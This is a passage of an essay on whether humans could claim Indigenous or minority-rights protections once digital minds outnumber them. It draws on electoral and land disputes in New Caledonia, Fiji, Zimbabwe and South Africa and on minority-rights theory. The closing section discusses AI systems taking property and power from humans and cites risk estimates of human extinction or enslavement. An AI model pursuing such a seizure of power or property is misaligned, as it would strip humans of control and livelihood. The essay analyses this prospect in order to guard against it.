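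The judges thought that ten years "might appear disproportionate". It was as long as two terms of Congress, whose laws Py had to obey from the day he arrived. In an earlier case from northern Italy, voters for a regional council had needed only four years' residence. France won because a clause in the European Convention on Human Rights allows for "local requirements" in overseas territories. The judges held that the residence rule had helped to end a bloody conflict and that the arrangements were "incomplete and provisional", a stage towards a decision about independence.

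They also quoted the UN committee's approval of the residence periods. This was weak support, because the committee had approved them only for referendums on self-determination, while Py wanted to vote in ordinary elections. The unanimous judgment depends much more on New Caledonia's recent violence than on any general right of earlier inhabitants to a larger say.

### A residence rule for digital minds

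Humans could not use either decision to justify a humans-only ballot, because it would be too similar to the Kanak-only vote that France ruled out. A residence rule would be easier to defend, because digital minds could satisfy it by waiting. Suppose they had to exist for ten years before voting and their number doubled every year. Only one in 1,024 would be old enough, so out of 80 billion, about 78 million could vote alongside 8 billion humans. But if the digital population stopped growing at 80 billion, all of them would qualify within ten years, so the rule would give humans time to prepare but would not protect them permanently.

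The ten-year wait would also exclude a far larger share of people than the rule in *Gillot* did. In the late stage, it would keep almost 91 per cent of the adult population from voting until the ten years were up (counting every human as an adult, as the example does). A court that accepted an exclusion of under 8 per cent as proportionate might well reject this one. Minds that ran faster than humans would also experience the wait as much longer than ten years.

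Once the older digital minds had the vote, they might act like the Caldoches and join humans in keeping it from newer digital minds, whose numbers threatened both groups. This alliance would make a restricted electorate easier to maintain, but humans would have to share control of it from the start.

### From the freeze of 2007 to the unrest of 2024

Marleen Kappé recounts that France tightened the restriction in 2007, after the European judgment, by amending its constitution to freeze the electorate for Congress and the three provincial assemblies. People who had arrived after 1998 could then never qualify, however long they stayed. The journalist Nic Maclellan reports in Devpolicy's *After Bougival* (2026) that the restricted roll excluded an estimated 37,492 French nationals by the spring of 2026. That was roughly one in six voters on the general roll, more than twice the share in 1998.

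Voters rejected independence by 57 per cent to 43 in 2018 and by 53 to 47 in 2020. Independence parties asked France to postpone the third vote because of the Covid-19 pandemic, and boycotted it when France went ahead in December 2021. Loyalists, who want to stay French, regard the result as final. They argue that the restrictions were always temporary and that the process that justified them is over.

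In 2024 President Emmanuel Macron's government proposed to let French citizens vote in New Caledonia's local elections after ten years' residence (Rodriguez, 2024, *The Electoral Reform in New Caledonia as a Blessing in Disguise*). Local representatives feared that this would further weaken the Kanak people's position as a minority. Riots began in May and led to months of violence in which 14 people died. Macron eventually dropped the reform.

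The proposal's ten-year wait is longer than most democracies would impose on their own citizens, and it is the period that troubled the judges in *Py*. Even so, the proposal caused an uprising. The Kanak parties had accepted the Accord partly because of the restriction, so they saw its removal without their agreement as a breach of the settlement. Humans who relied on a special voting rule would face the same difficulty if a digital majority decided, on respectable democratic grounds, that the rule had served its purpose.

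### Bougival and the position in late 2026

Party leaders met French ministers at Bougival, near Paris, in July 2025 and produced a draft agreement. It would have made New Caledonia a state within the French Republic with its own nationality, while France would at first have kept control of defence, currency, policing and the courts. RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, reported that the plan would also have let people vote in local elections if they were born in the territory or had lived there for fifteen years. The FLNKS, the main independence coalition, rejected the agreement in August.

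France's Constitutional Council upheld the frozen roll that September. A mainly pro-France association had started the case (RNZ, 2025). In January 2026 the government tried to rescue Bougival with a supplementary agreement, which most parties in Congress signed. The FLNKS boycotted those talks too (RNZ, 2026). On 2 April the National Assembly rejected the necessary constitutional bill by 190 votes to 107, on a motion from Emmanuel Tjibaou, a pro-independence deputy from New Caledonia.

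Parliament then made a smaller change in May, admitting locally born people who had been missing from the restricted roll but not the partners of eligible voters. The Constitutional Council approved it. The change added 10,519 voters, according to Les Nouvelles Calédoniennes' *Provinciales : ces natifs qui votent pour la première fois* (2026). The final roll had 192,584 names. About 4,100 of the people estimated to be eligible under the change had Kanak customary status and about 6,400 did not, so it was not simply a measure against Kanak voters.

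Provincial elections followed on 28 June, two years late. According to an election report on WDEZ, the population was about 270,000, roughly 41 per cent Kanak and 24 per cent of European origin. In a second article, for the Lowy Institute (2026), Fisher found that the wider roll made little difference. Independence parties won 26 of the 54 seats in Congress, as they had in 2019, and loyalists won 24. Éveil océanien, a party with roots among Polynesian immigrants from elsewhere in the French Pacific, won the other four.

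Those four seats determined who governed. On 9 July, Les Nouvelles Calédoniennes' *Comment l'Éveil océanien et Les Loyalistes-Le Rassemblement ont trouvé un accord* (2026) reported a pact between Éveil océanien and the loyalists that gave them a majority of two. By late August, the head of Éveil océanien led the government. The same newspaper's *Pourquoi le FLNKS n'ira pas à Paris* (2026) reported that the FLNKS had refused to join his delegation to Paris and complained of being shut out of the territory's institutions. The restricted roll had kept independence parties competitive but could not stop the other parties from combining against them.

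Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu had promised a full agreement on New Caledonia's future by the end of 2026, according to Asia Pacific Report's *French Constitutional Council approves changes to New Caledonia's electoral roll* (2026). Les Nouvelles Calédoniennes' *Le FLNKS soutient Jean-Luc Mélenchon et prépare sa réorganisation* (2026) reported that in November the FLNKS still opposed the Bougival agreement and was waiting for talks with France to resume. Some of the draft may survive, since the Union progressiste en Mélanésie, a smaller independence party, considers the agreement over but wants to keep the draft's plans for a state and a nationality, according to Les Nouvelles Calédoniennes' *L'UPM acte la fin de Bougival et se tourne vers 2027* (2026). France is due to hold a presidential election in April 2027, so the parties may have to negotiate with a government that has quite different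 views.

### The order in which power was lost

Losing their majority did not by itself cause the earlier inhabitants to lose control in any of these places. The French took control from the Kanak people by force while the Kanak were still nearly the whole population. Hawaiians lost control at about the time their majority ended, but to a group much smaller than themselves. Indigenous Fijians recovered much of their power at independence, when they were already outnumbered. As in South Africa and Bolivia, the larger group did not always hold power.

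Population size mattered most once elections decided who governed, as in Fiji in April 1987 and in New Caledonia's referendums, but wealth could matter much earlier. The Hawaiian planters had economic power well before they used their militia to gain political power. Indo-Fijians were prominent in business and sugar farming but had no comparable armed force, so one army officer could overturn their election victory in a morning.

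Law worked best when it prevented the sale of something that the earlier inhabitants could not get back. Fiji's ban on land sales did this for more than a century, through several coups and constitutions. Laws about who could govern were less durable, because whoever controlled the armed forces could replace those laws. Three Pacific territories are too few to establish a general rule, but they suggest that humans should worry about who owns land and who controls armed force long before digital minds outnumber them.

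Fiji also shows the harm that relying on force can do. Indigenous Fijians kept control by force in 1987, and an unfair constitution, mass emigration and two more coups followed. A human army that suspended elections to keep digital minds out of power might not succeed, since by then it would probably depend on software.

### Where the comparison with digital minds fails

All three histories involve an outside empire. American troops helped to end the Hawaiian monarchy, Britain brought Indian workers to Fiji, and France sent settlers to New Caledonia. Digital minds would have no empire supporting them, unless one country used them to dominate others. But outsiders also provided much of the protection for earlier inhabitants. Britain stopped the land sales in Fiji, and France wrote the restricted electorate into its constitution and defended it before international bodies. Humans in a single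 world electorate would have no distant government or foreign court to appeal to.

The digital population would also grow much faster than the newcomer populations did. The Hawaiian share of the population took 37 years to fall from 97 to 45 per cent. If the digital population doubled every year, the human share would fall from 89 to 50 per cent in three years. That is shorter than the five years since New Caledonia's last referendum, during which its parties have failed to agree on who may vote.

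The third difference is that humans would design the newcomers. Hawaiian ministers could choose which countries to recruit from, but not what the recruits' grandchildren would want. Developers could try to build digital minds that respected human land and institutions, and if that worked, humans might need much less legal protection than Hawaiians did. This would depend on a few companies training the digital minds correctly and wanting the same things as other humans.

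## Whether the reasons for protecting minorities cover the authors of the law

Even if humans in the late stage of the three-stage example fitted the Martínez Cobo definition, they would not necessarily be owed the protections that go with it. The Toronto legal scholar Patrick Macklem argues in *Indigenous Recognition in International Law* (2008) that the criteria for recognising an Indigenous people should follow from the purpose of Indigenous rights. On that view, humans must also have suffered the wrong, or have the weakness, that the rights exist to address.

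### Five kinds of claim

Indigenous peoples do not all argue in the same way. Kingsbury (2016), in *Indigenous Peoples*, sorts their claims under five headings, which he had first distinguished in a 2001 article. He was describing existing Indigenous peoples, and the test of each heading against humanity is an extrapolation. Each responds, roughly, to a different problem:

- non-discrimination: the law or its officials treat some people worse than others
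- minority rights: a group is too small to protect its culture by voting
- self-determination: a people lacks control over its own affairs
- historic sovereignty: a state took over a people's power to govern itself and never lawfully ended it
- claims specific to Indigenous peoples: a people has lost, or may lose, the land and institutions that its way of life depends on

Non-discrimination covers humans most easily, because it applies regardless of who wrote the law or how large the group is. In 2005 the UN's committee on racial discrimination concluded that New Zealand's Foreshore and Seabed Act discriminated against Māori by extinguishing their customary title and giving them no means of redress. If a parliament of digital minds cancelled land titles held by humans but not those held by digital minds, humans would have the same complaint.

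Humans in the late stage would have more trouble with a law that treated everyone alike. A uniform land tax, set at a level that data centres could afford, might drive out every farmer. While states were negotiating the 2007 Declaration, several governments argued that Indigenous people needed only ordinary human rights, conscientiously applied. Many Indigenous groups answered that gross injustices had accompanied talk of equal rights in the past. Humans would probably come to agree with the Indigenous groups, though they had sided with the governments while they held power themselves.

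Minority rights deal with permanent outvoting. Somebody loses every vote, so a group is not wronged just by losing one, but it has a complaint if it loses nearly every time on the matters it cares about most, with no prospect of joining a winning side. Humans would be in that position if digital minds voted as a bloc on those matters. Article 27 applies regardless of how a group became a minority, so humanity's past would not count against it.

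But minority rights give less than Indigenous status does. Kingsbury observes that governments have accepted some form of self-determination for Indigenous peoples but generally not for minorities. Many regard "Indigenous peoples" as a closed category with a historical justification, while they think almost anybody could join the category of "minorities". The Indigenous category would no longer be closed if it admitted 8 billion humans.

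Self-determination also covers the peoples who wrote the law. The 1966 covenants give it to "all peoples", including those that once ruled others, so the Danes and the French already have it and would not lose it if their neighbours came to outnumber them. Kingsbury distinguishes two ways of understanding the right. In decolonisation, it usually led to a new state. In the Declaration, it mostly concerns the terms on which a people lives inside an existing state. Article 4 promises autonomy in internal and local affairs, while Article 46 protects the state's territory. *Indigenous minorities' claims to land* bases Indigenous land claims on the same idea, as an alternative to Waldron's approach. Danes outnumbered in Denmark could therefore ask to run their own schools and councils, but not to govern neighbouring digital minds, who might be a people too.

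Humans would have better evidence of historic sovereignty than any earlier claimant, since their states have seats at the UN and archives full of treaties, but they would find it harder to show that anyone had wrongfully taken it. If Denmark gave digital minds the vote by a lawful constitutional amendment, the Danish state would continue with more citizens, just as men did not lose their sovereignty over New Zealand when women got the vote in 1893. A seizure of power would be different, but even then Kingsbury points to a practical obstacle: after migration, the old sovereign's people may be only a minority in the territory they want back.

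### Repair and prevention

The claims specific to Indigenous peoples rest on several kinds of reasons, one of which is repair for past wrongs. McMillan and Rigney quote Kingsbury's earlier remark that the concept is controversial partly because it seems to justify distinctive rights by the past destruction of a people's territorial entitlements and political autonomy. Humans could not use this reason until someone had wronged them, and in the late stage nobody yet has. Article 28 of the Declaration, on redress for land taken without consent, would therefore not apply.

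Other provisions are meant to prevent wrongs. Article 10 forbids the removal of Indigenous peoples from their land without their free, prior and informed consent, so a people facing eviction can invoke it before they are removed. In a 2006 case about the Sawhoyamaxa community in Paraguay, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights also considered what a people would lose. It held that a claim to the return of land lasts as long as the people's special relationship with the land does. Ceremonies or seasonal hunting can maintain that relationship, and the claim does not lapse while someone is keeping the people off the land. A human community with ties of this kind would have much the same reason for protection, whatever its ancestors had done to others.

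Some of the rights would be of little use to humans even if they qualified. In *Yatama v Nicaragua* (2005), the same court ruled for an Indigenous political association that the authorities had kept out of elections under a law that applied to every party. It held that Indigenous people must be able to take part in state bodies in proportion to their population. This was a gain for the people of Nicaragua's Atlantic coast, but in the late stage the same rule would entitle humans to about 9 per cent of the seats, which equal votes ought to give them anyway.

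### Macklem on the distribution of sovereignty

Macklem thinks that a community with long ties to a region and a history of disruption deserves attention, but that Kingsbury's open-ended criteria don't explain why it should have Indigenous rights rather than minority rights or ordinary human rights. Without an explanation, linguistic minorities and impoverished majorities might qualify as well. He asks, "Are we all indigenous peoples now?" He meant the question as a warning, but people who argue that humanity counts as an Indigenous people would have to answer yes.

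Macklem's own explanation begins with international law, which determines which communities count as states and gives them the legal power to rule people and territory. During Europe's expansion, a state could acquire inhabited land by conquest or cession, and unoccupied land by discovering it. European states came to treat Indigenous territory as legally unoccupied, or *terra nullius*, so that they needed neither a war nor a treaty to acquire it. International law no longer lets states acquire territory by discovery or conquest, but it still upholds the sovereignty they acquired in those ways. Indigenous peoples therefore live under states whose authority rests on a refusal to recognise their ancestors as sovereign. For Macklem, Indigenous rights exist to reduce the harm done by that refusal, while leaving the states in place.

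Humanity as a whole has no such grievance, because every sovereign state is a human one. International law denied recognition to particular peoples for the benefit of other humans. The Wiradjuri can complain of this but the Australian government cannot, and creating digital minds would not change that. Of the accounts of Indigenous rights considered so far, Macklem's gives existing Indigenous peoples the clearest reason to object to a claim by humanity as a whole.

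His account supports protecting digital minds instead. In the early stage they would live under some two hundred states they had no part in founding, and the law would treat them as property. That is uncomfortably close to *terra nullius*, under which the presence of Indigenous peoples had no legal consequences. Still, digital minds would meet neither Macklem's criteria nor the Martínez Cobo definition, because they have no earlier digital society to continue.

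Digital minds would also have less reason to complain about human-made laws as time passed. Every child is born under laws that other people made, and that is a serious complaint only while the child has no prospect of changing them. By the late stage, digital minds would have equal votes and could repeal any laws they disliked, unless humans had made some very hard to repeal.

Macklem explains minority rights in a similar way. According to the abstract in Turtle Talk's *Patrick Macklem on Minority Rights in International Law* (2008), he bases them on wrongs that the international legal order produces, rather than on the universal value of religion, culture and language. This version might help some humans. Suppose that Denmark was still 99 per cent human when a treaty merged all states into the single electorate of the example. The treaty would have turned the Danes into a powerless minority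 overnight, and the new legal order would owe them something for that. Danes who had campaigned for the treaty would have a weaker claim.

### Kymlicka on cultural disadvantage

The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka defends minority rights on grounds that don't depend on a past wrong. People decide how to live by choosing among the options their culture gives them. According to Perry (2014), in *Autonomy, Culture and Nationality in Will Kymlicka’s Liberal Multiculturalism*, Kymlicka's central claim is that personal autonomy requires a "societal culture". By this Kymlicka means a culture with a shared language and institutions that cover most of life, such as schools, workplaces and government. Members of a majority get one without effort. A minority can lose its culture because other people outvote it on policy and outbid it for land, and its members did not choose to be born into the smaller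 group.

Humans in the late stage would face ten times as many voters and bidders, but it is less obvious what they would lose. Danish, for example, might have more speakers than ever, most of them digital. In *Populist Multiculturalism*, Patten distinguishes cultural loss from mere change by proposing that a culture is lost when its present members lose control over how the next generation is socialised. On this view, the culture survives if newcomers learn their habits from institutions that the members run, however different the newcomers look.

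By that test, human culture would be fairly safe as long as humans trained the digital minds, but in danger once digital minds trained their own successors and ran the schools that human children attended, even if every lesson was in Danish.

Perry thinks autonomy requires a less demanding kind of cultural membership than Kymlicka supposes, and Patten denies that individual freedom depends on the security of any particular culture. A Breton, for example, can lead a free life in French. But the objection is weaker for humans, because a culture made by minds without bodies might not include restaurants, football or sleep. To join it, a human might have to give up having a body, which is a much greater change than learning a language, as a Breton must do to join the majority. Kymlicka's reason may therefore apply more strongly to humans in the late stage than to many of the minorities he had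 in mind.

### The authorship objection

Minority rights, self-determination and Kymlicka's argument all concern a group's present position and ignore its record. A digital citizen in the late stage might well reply that the record matters, for these reasons:

1. Humans chose the rules, including majority rule and the free sale of land.
2. They benefited from those rules while they were the majority, and went on benefiting in the middle stage, when 8 billion digital minds had no vote.
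3. They created the newcomers who now outnumber them.
4. They could have protected themselves while they still held power, for example by limiting copying, and they failed to do it.

If all this is true, the digital citizen could say that humans have no claim to special treatment now that the same rules work against them.

Nobody seems to have made this objection to humanity in print. Patten comes closest in a passage about minorities that used to dominate, such as white South Africans. He thinks members of such a group may forfeit their right to equal recognition of their culture if they helped to sustain past injustice, or if they failed to reform the parts of the culture that had supported it. Humans who had repeatedly voted to keep digital minds off the electoral roll would be obvious candidates. But Patten says only that such people "may have forfeited" the right, and he makes forfeiture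 depend on what they did.

Some of the four steps are weaker than others. Having chosen the rules matters little, because people can support majority rule without agreeing to every result. For example, a man who helped write his club's constitution can still object when the other members vote to take his property.

Having benefited from the law weakens humans' claim to protection more than having written it does. Humans who refused digital minds any safeguards in the middle stage could hardly demand the same safeguards a few years later. But this objection is about inconsistency, so it would fail if humans had offered digital minds fair terms at that stage.

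Humans created the newcomers, and people who bring others into existence owe them a decent start. That may be a reason for humans to pay for hardware. But it does not entitle the newcomers to do as they like with their creators' property, just as coming of age does not entitle children to take over the family house.

The last step depends on whether humans could have protected themselves. If one government had restricted copying on its own, the data centres would have moved abroad, so protection might have needed many governments to agree at once. Even people who were careless usually lose only part of their claim. For example, courts often reduce the damages of an injured driver who wasn't wearing a seat belt, but hospitals still treat the driver.

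### Replies on behalf of later humans

The most natural reply is that the humans who need protection did not write the law. Somebody born in 2100 had no say in what voters decided in 2050. This reply is good if the change takes generations, but poor if only six years or so separate the early stage from the late one, because nearly every human over about 24 in the late stage would have been old enough to vote in the early one.

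A better reply is that most humans had little influence over the few companies that built digital minds and the few governments that allowed it. A shareholder in one of those companies helped create the new world in a way that a nurse in Vanuatu did not. Existing Indigenous peoples have the strongest reply, since other people wrote the law over their objections and often without giving them a vote.

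This reply is hard to combine with a claim on behalf of all humanity, because humans who seek protection as a single group can't easily insist on answering for their conduct only as individuals. The nurse would do better to claim as a citizen of Vanuatu, or as a member of her own people, than as a representative of humanity. This is another reason to prefer separate claims by human peoples to one claim by the species.

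The third reply is that a group that once held power can still need protection, and Transylvania provides a precedent. Hungarians governed the region until the end of the First World War, and a Hungarian law of 1907 put pressure on schools for other nationalities to teach Hungarian. Then Romania took over. In 1919 the Allied powers had Romania sign a treaty that let its minorities run their own schools in their own languages and promised the Szeklers, a Hungarian-speaking community, local autonomy in education and religion. The drafters knew who had written the earlier school laws, but they protected the Hungarians anyway because a government might now close Hungarian schools.

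The League of Nations enforced the treaty weakly, so the treaty is a better precedent for the principle than for the results. It also shows where the authorship objection succeeds. The treaty protected Hungarian schools and churches but gave Hungarians no greater share of government than other citizens had. Humans in the late stage could similarly ask for protection against present dangers, but they would have much less right to compensation for the loss of supremacy alone, or to keep the privileges they had enjoyed under their own rules.

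### The debate about rights for majorities

In the middle stage, humans would still have every vote but could foresee losing their dominance. Political theorists have argued for about a decade over what a majority in that position may do to protect itself, though they were writing about immigration to Europe.

Liav Orgad opened the debate with a book in 2015. In answer to his critics, Orgad (2016), in *The Law of Majorities*, holds that majorities have the same interests in identity and personal autonomy that justify minority rights. He quotes Kymlicka's own remark that English speakers in the United States would mobilise to protect their language if they were ever outnumbered. Orgad recognises four kinds of "needy" majority:

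- victimised majorities, with a history of persecution, such as Jews in Israel
- minoritised majorities, which outnumber a minority but feel like one themselves, such as Poles in relation to Germans
- regional-minority majorities, which are a majority at home but a minority in the wider region, such as Latvians beside Russia
- diminishing majorities, whose share of the population is falling

The examples come from the sociologist Christian Joppke's reading of the book. Humans in the middle stage would be a diminishing majority on a scale no European country has approached. If states survived into the late stage, the people of a country with few data centres would resemble the Latvians. Koopmans and Orgad (2020) make a stronger, general case in *Majority-minority constellations*, arguing that the moral justifications for cultural minority rights should also apply to majorities.

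In *Majorities Need No Rights* (Verfassungsblog, 2016), Joppke allows that special rights might be justified in the first three situations, but he thinks Orgad's main case, the diminishing majority, needs only the individual rights that liberal constitutions already contain. This criticism is fair, because Orgad would let a majority defend little more than its core constitutional principles. But Joppke's confidence comes from the "strong and uncontested states" of Western Europe, which belong to the majorities he is reassuring. In the late stage, the constitution would belong mainly to digital voters, who could amend the individual rights that humans relied on.

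Dumbrava (2016) makes a different criticism in *Anticipatory minority rights for majorities turning into minorities*. He thinks minority rights compensate for historical injustice and unfair disadvantage, whereas majority rights would preserve a group's dominance beyond what justice requires. A majority that fears for its future should therefore support strong minority rights now, so that it can rely on them later. This advice would help late-stage humans only if minority rights do more than make up for historical injustice. Dumbrava also mentions present imbalances of power, and humans would have many of those to cite.

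Orgad replies that minority rights may come too late and give too little. A culture used to having a state might not survive with only a few schools and local councils of its own, and he thinks the majority may then protect its majority status. This seems doubtful for most human customs, since the Sami have kept many of theirs without a state. His argument is more persuasive about the physical conditions of human life. Digital minds do not breathe, and a self-governing human district could not keep its air clean if a digital parliament let everyone else pollute it. Even so, humans would need a veto over only a few such laws, which they could have without a permanent majority.

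Kymlicka himself draws the opposite conclusion to Orgad. He argues in *Nationhood, Multiculturalism, and the Ethics of Membership* (2022) that ideas of nationhood impose "membership penalties" on minorities, and that stronger minority rights are the remedy. Baycan-Herzog (2026), in *A Moderate Methodological Nationalist Critique of Multicultural Nationalism*, describes the findings that worried him: majorities judge minorities less deserving of social rights and less legitimate when they make political demands. Digital minds would presumably suffer from such judgements in the early stage, and humans might in the late stage, especially if they drew welfare payments from an economy that no longer needed their work.

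### What a shrinking majority may do

Patten takes a position between Orgad and his critics. He thinks the subject is worth studying even though majorities can protect themselves by voting, because having the power to do something does not make it legitimate. But he finds no general right to preserve a majority culture. He argues that people have a right to fair treatment of their cultural attachments, which normally means equal recognition for everyone, and he allows majorities to go beyond equal recognition in only three situations.

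One is a majority recovering from domination by a minority. After apartheid ended, Black South Africans could still find that universities and street names reflected their former rulers. Patten thinks they may claim special recognition until the balance is restored, and perhaps longer as reparation. In the late stage, digital minds could use this argument but humans could not, because digital minds would be a majority that had recently got the vote in a world where humans had named the streets and written the syllabuses.

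Another is a collective action problem, in which people who value their culture each have a reason to act in ways that together destroy it. Patten mentions Quebec, where parents may want French to survive but also want their own children to have the advantages of English. He also mentions land sales to outsiders, a problem that the Fijian ban on selling clan land addresses. Human parents could face a similar problem when choosing teachers. Each family might do best to hire a cheap and brilliant digital tutor, but together they would hand over the upbringing of the next generation to digital minds, and Patten thinks a culture is lost through this kind of handover.

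He would let a state restrict such choices if few people object and the burden on them is small. A rule that human schools must employ some human teachers might pass that test. A ban on digital tutors probably would not, because it would do the most harm to children in places that had never had enough good teachers.

In the last situation, a state could decide either way without wronging anyone, as when it chooses whether to join the European Union on fair terms. Patten thinks a majority may consider its culture in such a choice, and he cautiously extends this to some decisions about the level of immigration. He would not extend it to refugees or people seeking to reunite with their families, because they have weighty interests at stake.

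This is the most useful part of his argument for humans, because a government that declines to create a digital mind turns nobody away. On most views, a mind that nobody has made yet has no claim to come into existence, although some utilitarians would disagree. Humans therefore have more freedom to limit the number of new digital minds than to limit immigration. That freedom is limited, since existing digital minds might want to copy themselves as much as humans want children. It also ends once a digital mind has been created, because denying the vote to an existing mind would wrong it.

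A majority that expects to lose its position can thus help itself most before the newcomers exist, and after that it does best to follow Dumbrava's advice. In the early stage, the minority that needs protection is the 1 billion digital minds. If humans gave them secure hardware, control over their own communities and a way to block laws that threatened their survival, humans would be setting terms that they would later need themselves. Humans could also answer the most damaging part of the authorship objection, that they benefited from rules they would not have accepted as the minority. The offer would look less generous in the last months of the middle stage, when humans could already calculate how soon they would need the same protections.

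## Protections written in advance by a group still in power

Indigenous status might come too late to help humans. So while they still control the law, they could instead write their own protections and entrench them, making them harder to change than ordinary law. White minorities in southern Africa tried this shortly before they gave up power, and several writers have proposed versions of it for a world with digital minds.

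### How entrenchment works

Many constitutions entrench a rule by requiring a larger majority to change it. That would do little to protect humans in the late stage of the three-stage example, when they have 8 billion of 88 billion votes. If everyone voted, digital minds could meet a two-thirds requirement without human support as long as 73 per cent of them agreed. A three-quarters requirement would raise that figure to about 83 per cent, and a 90 per cent requirement to 99 per cent. Humans could block a change by themselves only if the threshold was above 91 per cent, and any digital group of the same size could then block changes too.

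Requiring the protected group's consent works better. Under Article V of the US Constitution, no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. California now has more than 60 times as many people as Wyoming, and each still elects two senators. A similar clause could require a majority of human voters to approve any change to the rules on human land. But people can entrench a wrong in the same way. Article V also barred any amendment before 1808 that would have let Congress ban the import of enslaved people.

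An entrenched rule depends on later judges, officials and soldiers continuing to obey it after its authors have lost the power to enforce it. A determined government can also follow the letter of the rule while defeating its purpose. Under South Africa's first constitution, parliament needed a two-thirds vote of both houses sitting together to remove mixed-race voters in the Cape from the common electoral roll. The National Party did not have two-thirds, so in 1951 it passed the law by an ordinary majority, and the courts struck it down. In 1955 it enlarged the Senate from 48 to 89 members and filled it with supporters, which gave it the votes it needed the next year. The judges accepted the result. A digital government could pack an electorate more easily, by running more copies of voters who agreed with it.

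### Zimbabwe's reserved seats

Rhodesia's white government declared independence from Britain in 1965 to avoid majority rule. After a long guerrilla war, its leaders, their Black allies and the guerrilla movements met in London from September to December 1979. The conference report, *Southern Rhodesia Constitutional Conference Held at Lancaster House* (1979), sets out the constitution under which the country became independent as Zimbabwe in April 1980.

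White, mixed-race and Asian voters had a separate roll that elected 20 of the 100 members of the House of Assembly. Those 20 members chose 10 of the 40 senators. The House could change most of the constitution with 70 votes, but for seven years it could abolish those 20 seats only by a unanimous vote. The same requirement protected the bill of rights for ten years. Its property clause let the government take land only for listed purposes, including settling farmers on under-used land. The government had to pay adequate compensation promptly, and needed a court order if the owner objected.

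The new government never regarded the seats as permanent. The Christian Science Monitor's *Zimbabwe swears in its parliamentarians* reported that on the day the first members took their oaths in May 1980, a minister announced plans to renegotiate the seats. Robert Mugabe's party still waited until the seven years were up, and the House voted to abolish the seats in August 1987. The newspaper's *Zimbabwe whites lose special political status* reported that four white independents supplied the last of the 70 votes. The other 80 members would choose replacements to serve until the next election, so the ruling party could decide who represented the white minority.

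The Los Angeles Times' *Zimbabwe Moves to Limit Whites' Role* put whites at less than 2 per cent of the population that June, so they had more than ten times their proportional share of the House. This gave them little protection, since 20 members could not block an ordinary law. Once the seven years had passed, the white seats could also be abolished without any white support, because abolition needed only 70 votes and the common roll elected 80 members.

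The property clause lasted longer. Parliament weakened it soon after the ten years ended in 1990, but large-scale seizures began only in 2000, when Mugabe had just lost a referendum and risked losing the next election. The Independent reported that year that a constitutional amendment allowed the seizure of white-owned farms and made Britain liable for compensation. According to The Independent's *Zimbabwe votes for final steps to seize white farms*, a later amendment, passed by 103 votes to 29, abolished freehold titles and ended landowners' right to appeal against expropriation.

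In 2020 Zimbabwe's government agreed to pay former farmers $3.5 billion for buildings and other improvements, but nothing for the land. It had paid $508 million by October 2026, according to New Zimbabwe's *Zimbabwe’s payments to former white farmers reach $508million* (2026). The Zimbabwean's *White Zimbabwean Farmers Reportedly Return 25 Years After Mugabe Seizures* (2026) reported that only $12.6 million of that was cash and the rest was government bonds.

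Farmers backed by a foreign government did somewhat better. allAfrica's *Zimbabwe Pays U.S.$40m in Compensation to BIPPA-Protected Former White Farmers* (2026) covers 93 farms protected by investment treaties. Their owners had received 36 per cent of what they were due, compared with about 15 per cent for farmers under the 2020 agreement. In a single world electorate, humans would have no foreign government to back them.

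Zimbabwe's 2013 constitution also promises "indigenous" Zimbabweans who lost farms payment for the land itself. In practice, "indigenous" means Black Zimbabweans. The new majority decided who counted as indigenous and tied a property right to that definition, and a digital majority could do the same.

### South Africa's settlement

South Africa's National Party negotiated its way out of power between 1990 and 1994. Joe Slovo, a Communist leader allied with the African National Congress (ANC), broke a deadlock in 1992 by proposing "sunset clauses", which would give the old rulers a share of government for a fixed period. Under the interim constitution, which took effect on 27 April 1994, any party with at least 80 of the 400 seats in the National Assembly could appoint a deputy president until 1999. Any party with at least 20 seats was entitled to cabinet posts. The National Party won 82 seats,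 and F. W. de Klerk, the last white president, became a deputy president under Nelson Mandela.

The arrangement lasted two years. De Klerk had no veto in the cabinet, and the final constitution did not continue power-sharing, so he took his party into opposition in June 1996.

The old parliament had more success influencing the final constitution. It wrote 34 principles into the interim text and required a new Constitutional Court to check the final text against them. In September 1996 the court sent the first version back because parts of it did not comply with the principles, and the elected assembly, in which the ANC had a large majority, made the changes. The judges, who had no loyalty to the old government, enforced its bargain because the new government had also agreed to it.

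The property clause of South Africa's final constitution, section 25, is still in force. The state can expropriate property in the public interest, which includes land reform, if it pays just and equitable compensation. Courts weigh the market value against other factors, including how the owner acquired the property. Changing the clause takes two-thirds of the National Assembly and the support of six of the nine provinces. In December 2021 a bill to allow expropriation without compensation won 204 votes in the Assembly, 63 fewer than it needed.

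But the two-thirds requirement does not fully explain why the clause survived. After the 2004 election the ANC had 279 seats and governed all nine provinces, so it could have rewritten section 25 without other parties' votes. It probably chose not to partly because the clause already allowed land reform, a change might have driven investors away, and the seizures in Zimbabwe had shown how much damage the alternative might do. Many Black South Africans also owned homes that the clause protected. In Zimbabwe most Black farmers worked communal land without individual title, so they had little to lose when the government overrode other people's title deeds.

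Section 235 is much weaker. It came from an accord that the ANC, the government and the Freedom Front signed four days before the 1994 election. The Freedom Front's leader, Constand Viljoen, was a retired general who had helped to lead the Volksfront, the group that went to Geneva. The section allows recognition of self-determination for a community with a common culture and language, within a territory or in some other way, but only through national legislation, which Parliament has never passed. Orania, a small private town for Afrikaners, can cite the section but gets no powers from it. A similar clause for human communities would be easy to obtain but would protect them little unless humans wrote the detailed legislation before they lost power.

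### Giving AI systems a stake in property law

Humans might be safer if digital minds also owned property, because owners may defend property law. Dwarkesh Patel argues in *Give AIs a stake in the future* that AI will outcompete humans economically, so humanity's whole stake in the future depends on today's laws, contracts and property rights surviving. AI systems would then need a reason to preserve those laws and rights.

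The fullest version of the argument is *The case for AI property rights* (January 2026) by Guive Assadi, who works for Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers. Assadi imagines many kinds of AI with different abilities, all of which earn wages and own assets. If the strongest took everything from humans because humans no longer produced anything, weaker AIs would learn that owners lose their property once they stop being useful. Better models would eventually make every AI obsolete, so most AIs would have reason to oppose the seizure even if they didn't like humans or want anything from them.

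Assadi compares this to Alaska, where private and state property is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution and take it, but then nobody's property would be safe and people would stop investing. Salib and Goldstein (2026) also argue that rights to make contracts, hold property and bring lawsuits would make conflict less likely. Assadi says their argument depends on AIs wanting to buy human labour, while his does not. He also gives a commercial reason, which is that if an AI could keep its wages, a company would recover its training costs only by building an AI that wanted to pay them back.

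In the AXRP interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Assadi put the risk of human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5 to 10 per cent with AI property rights, and perhaps twice that without them. He accepts that his argument for these rights fails if a single AI quickly becomes more capable than everyone else combined, because it would have no one to trade with or fear.

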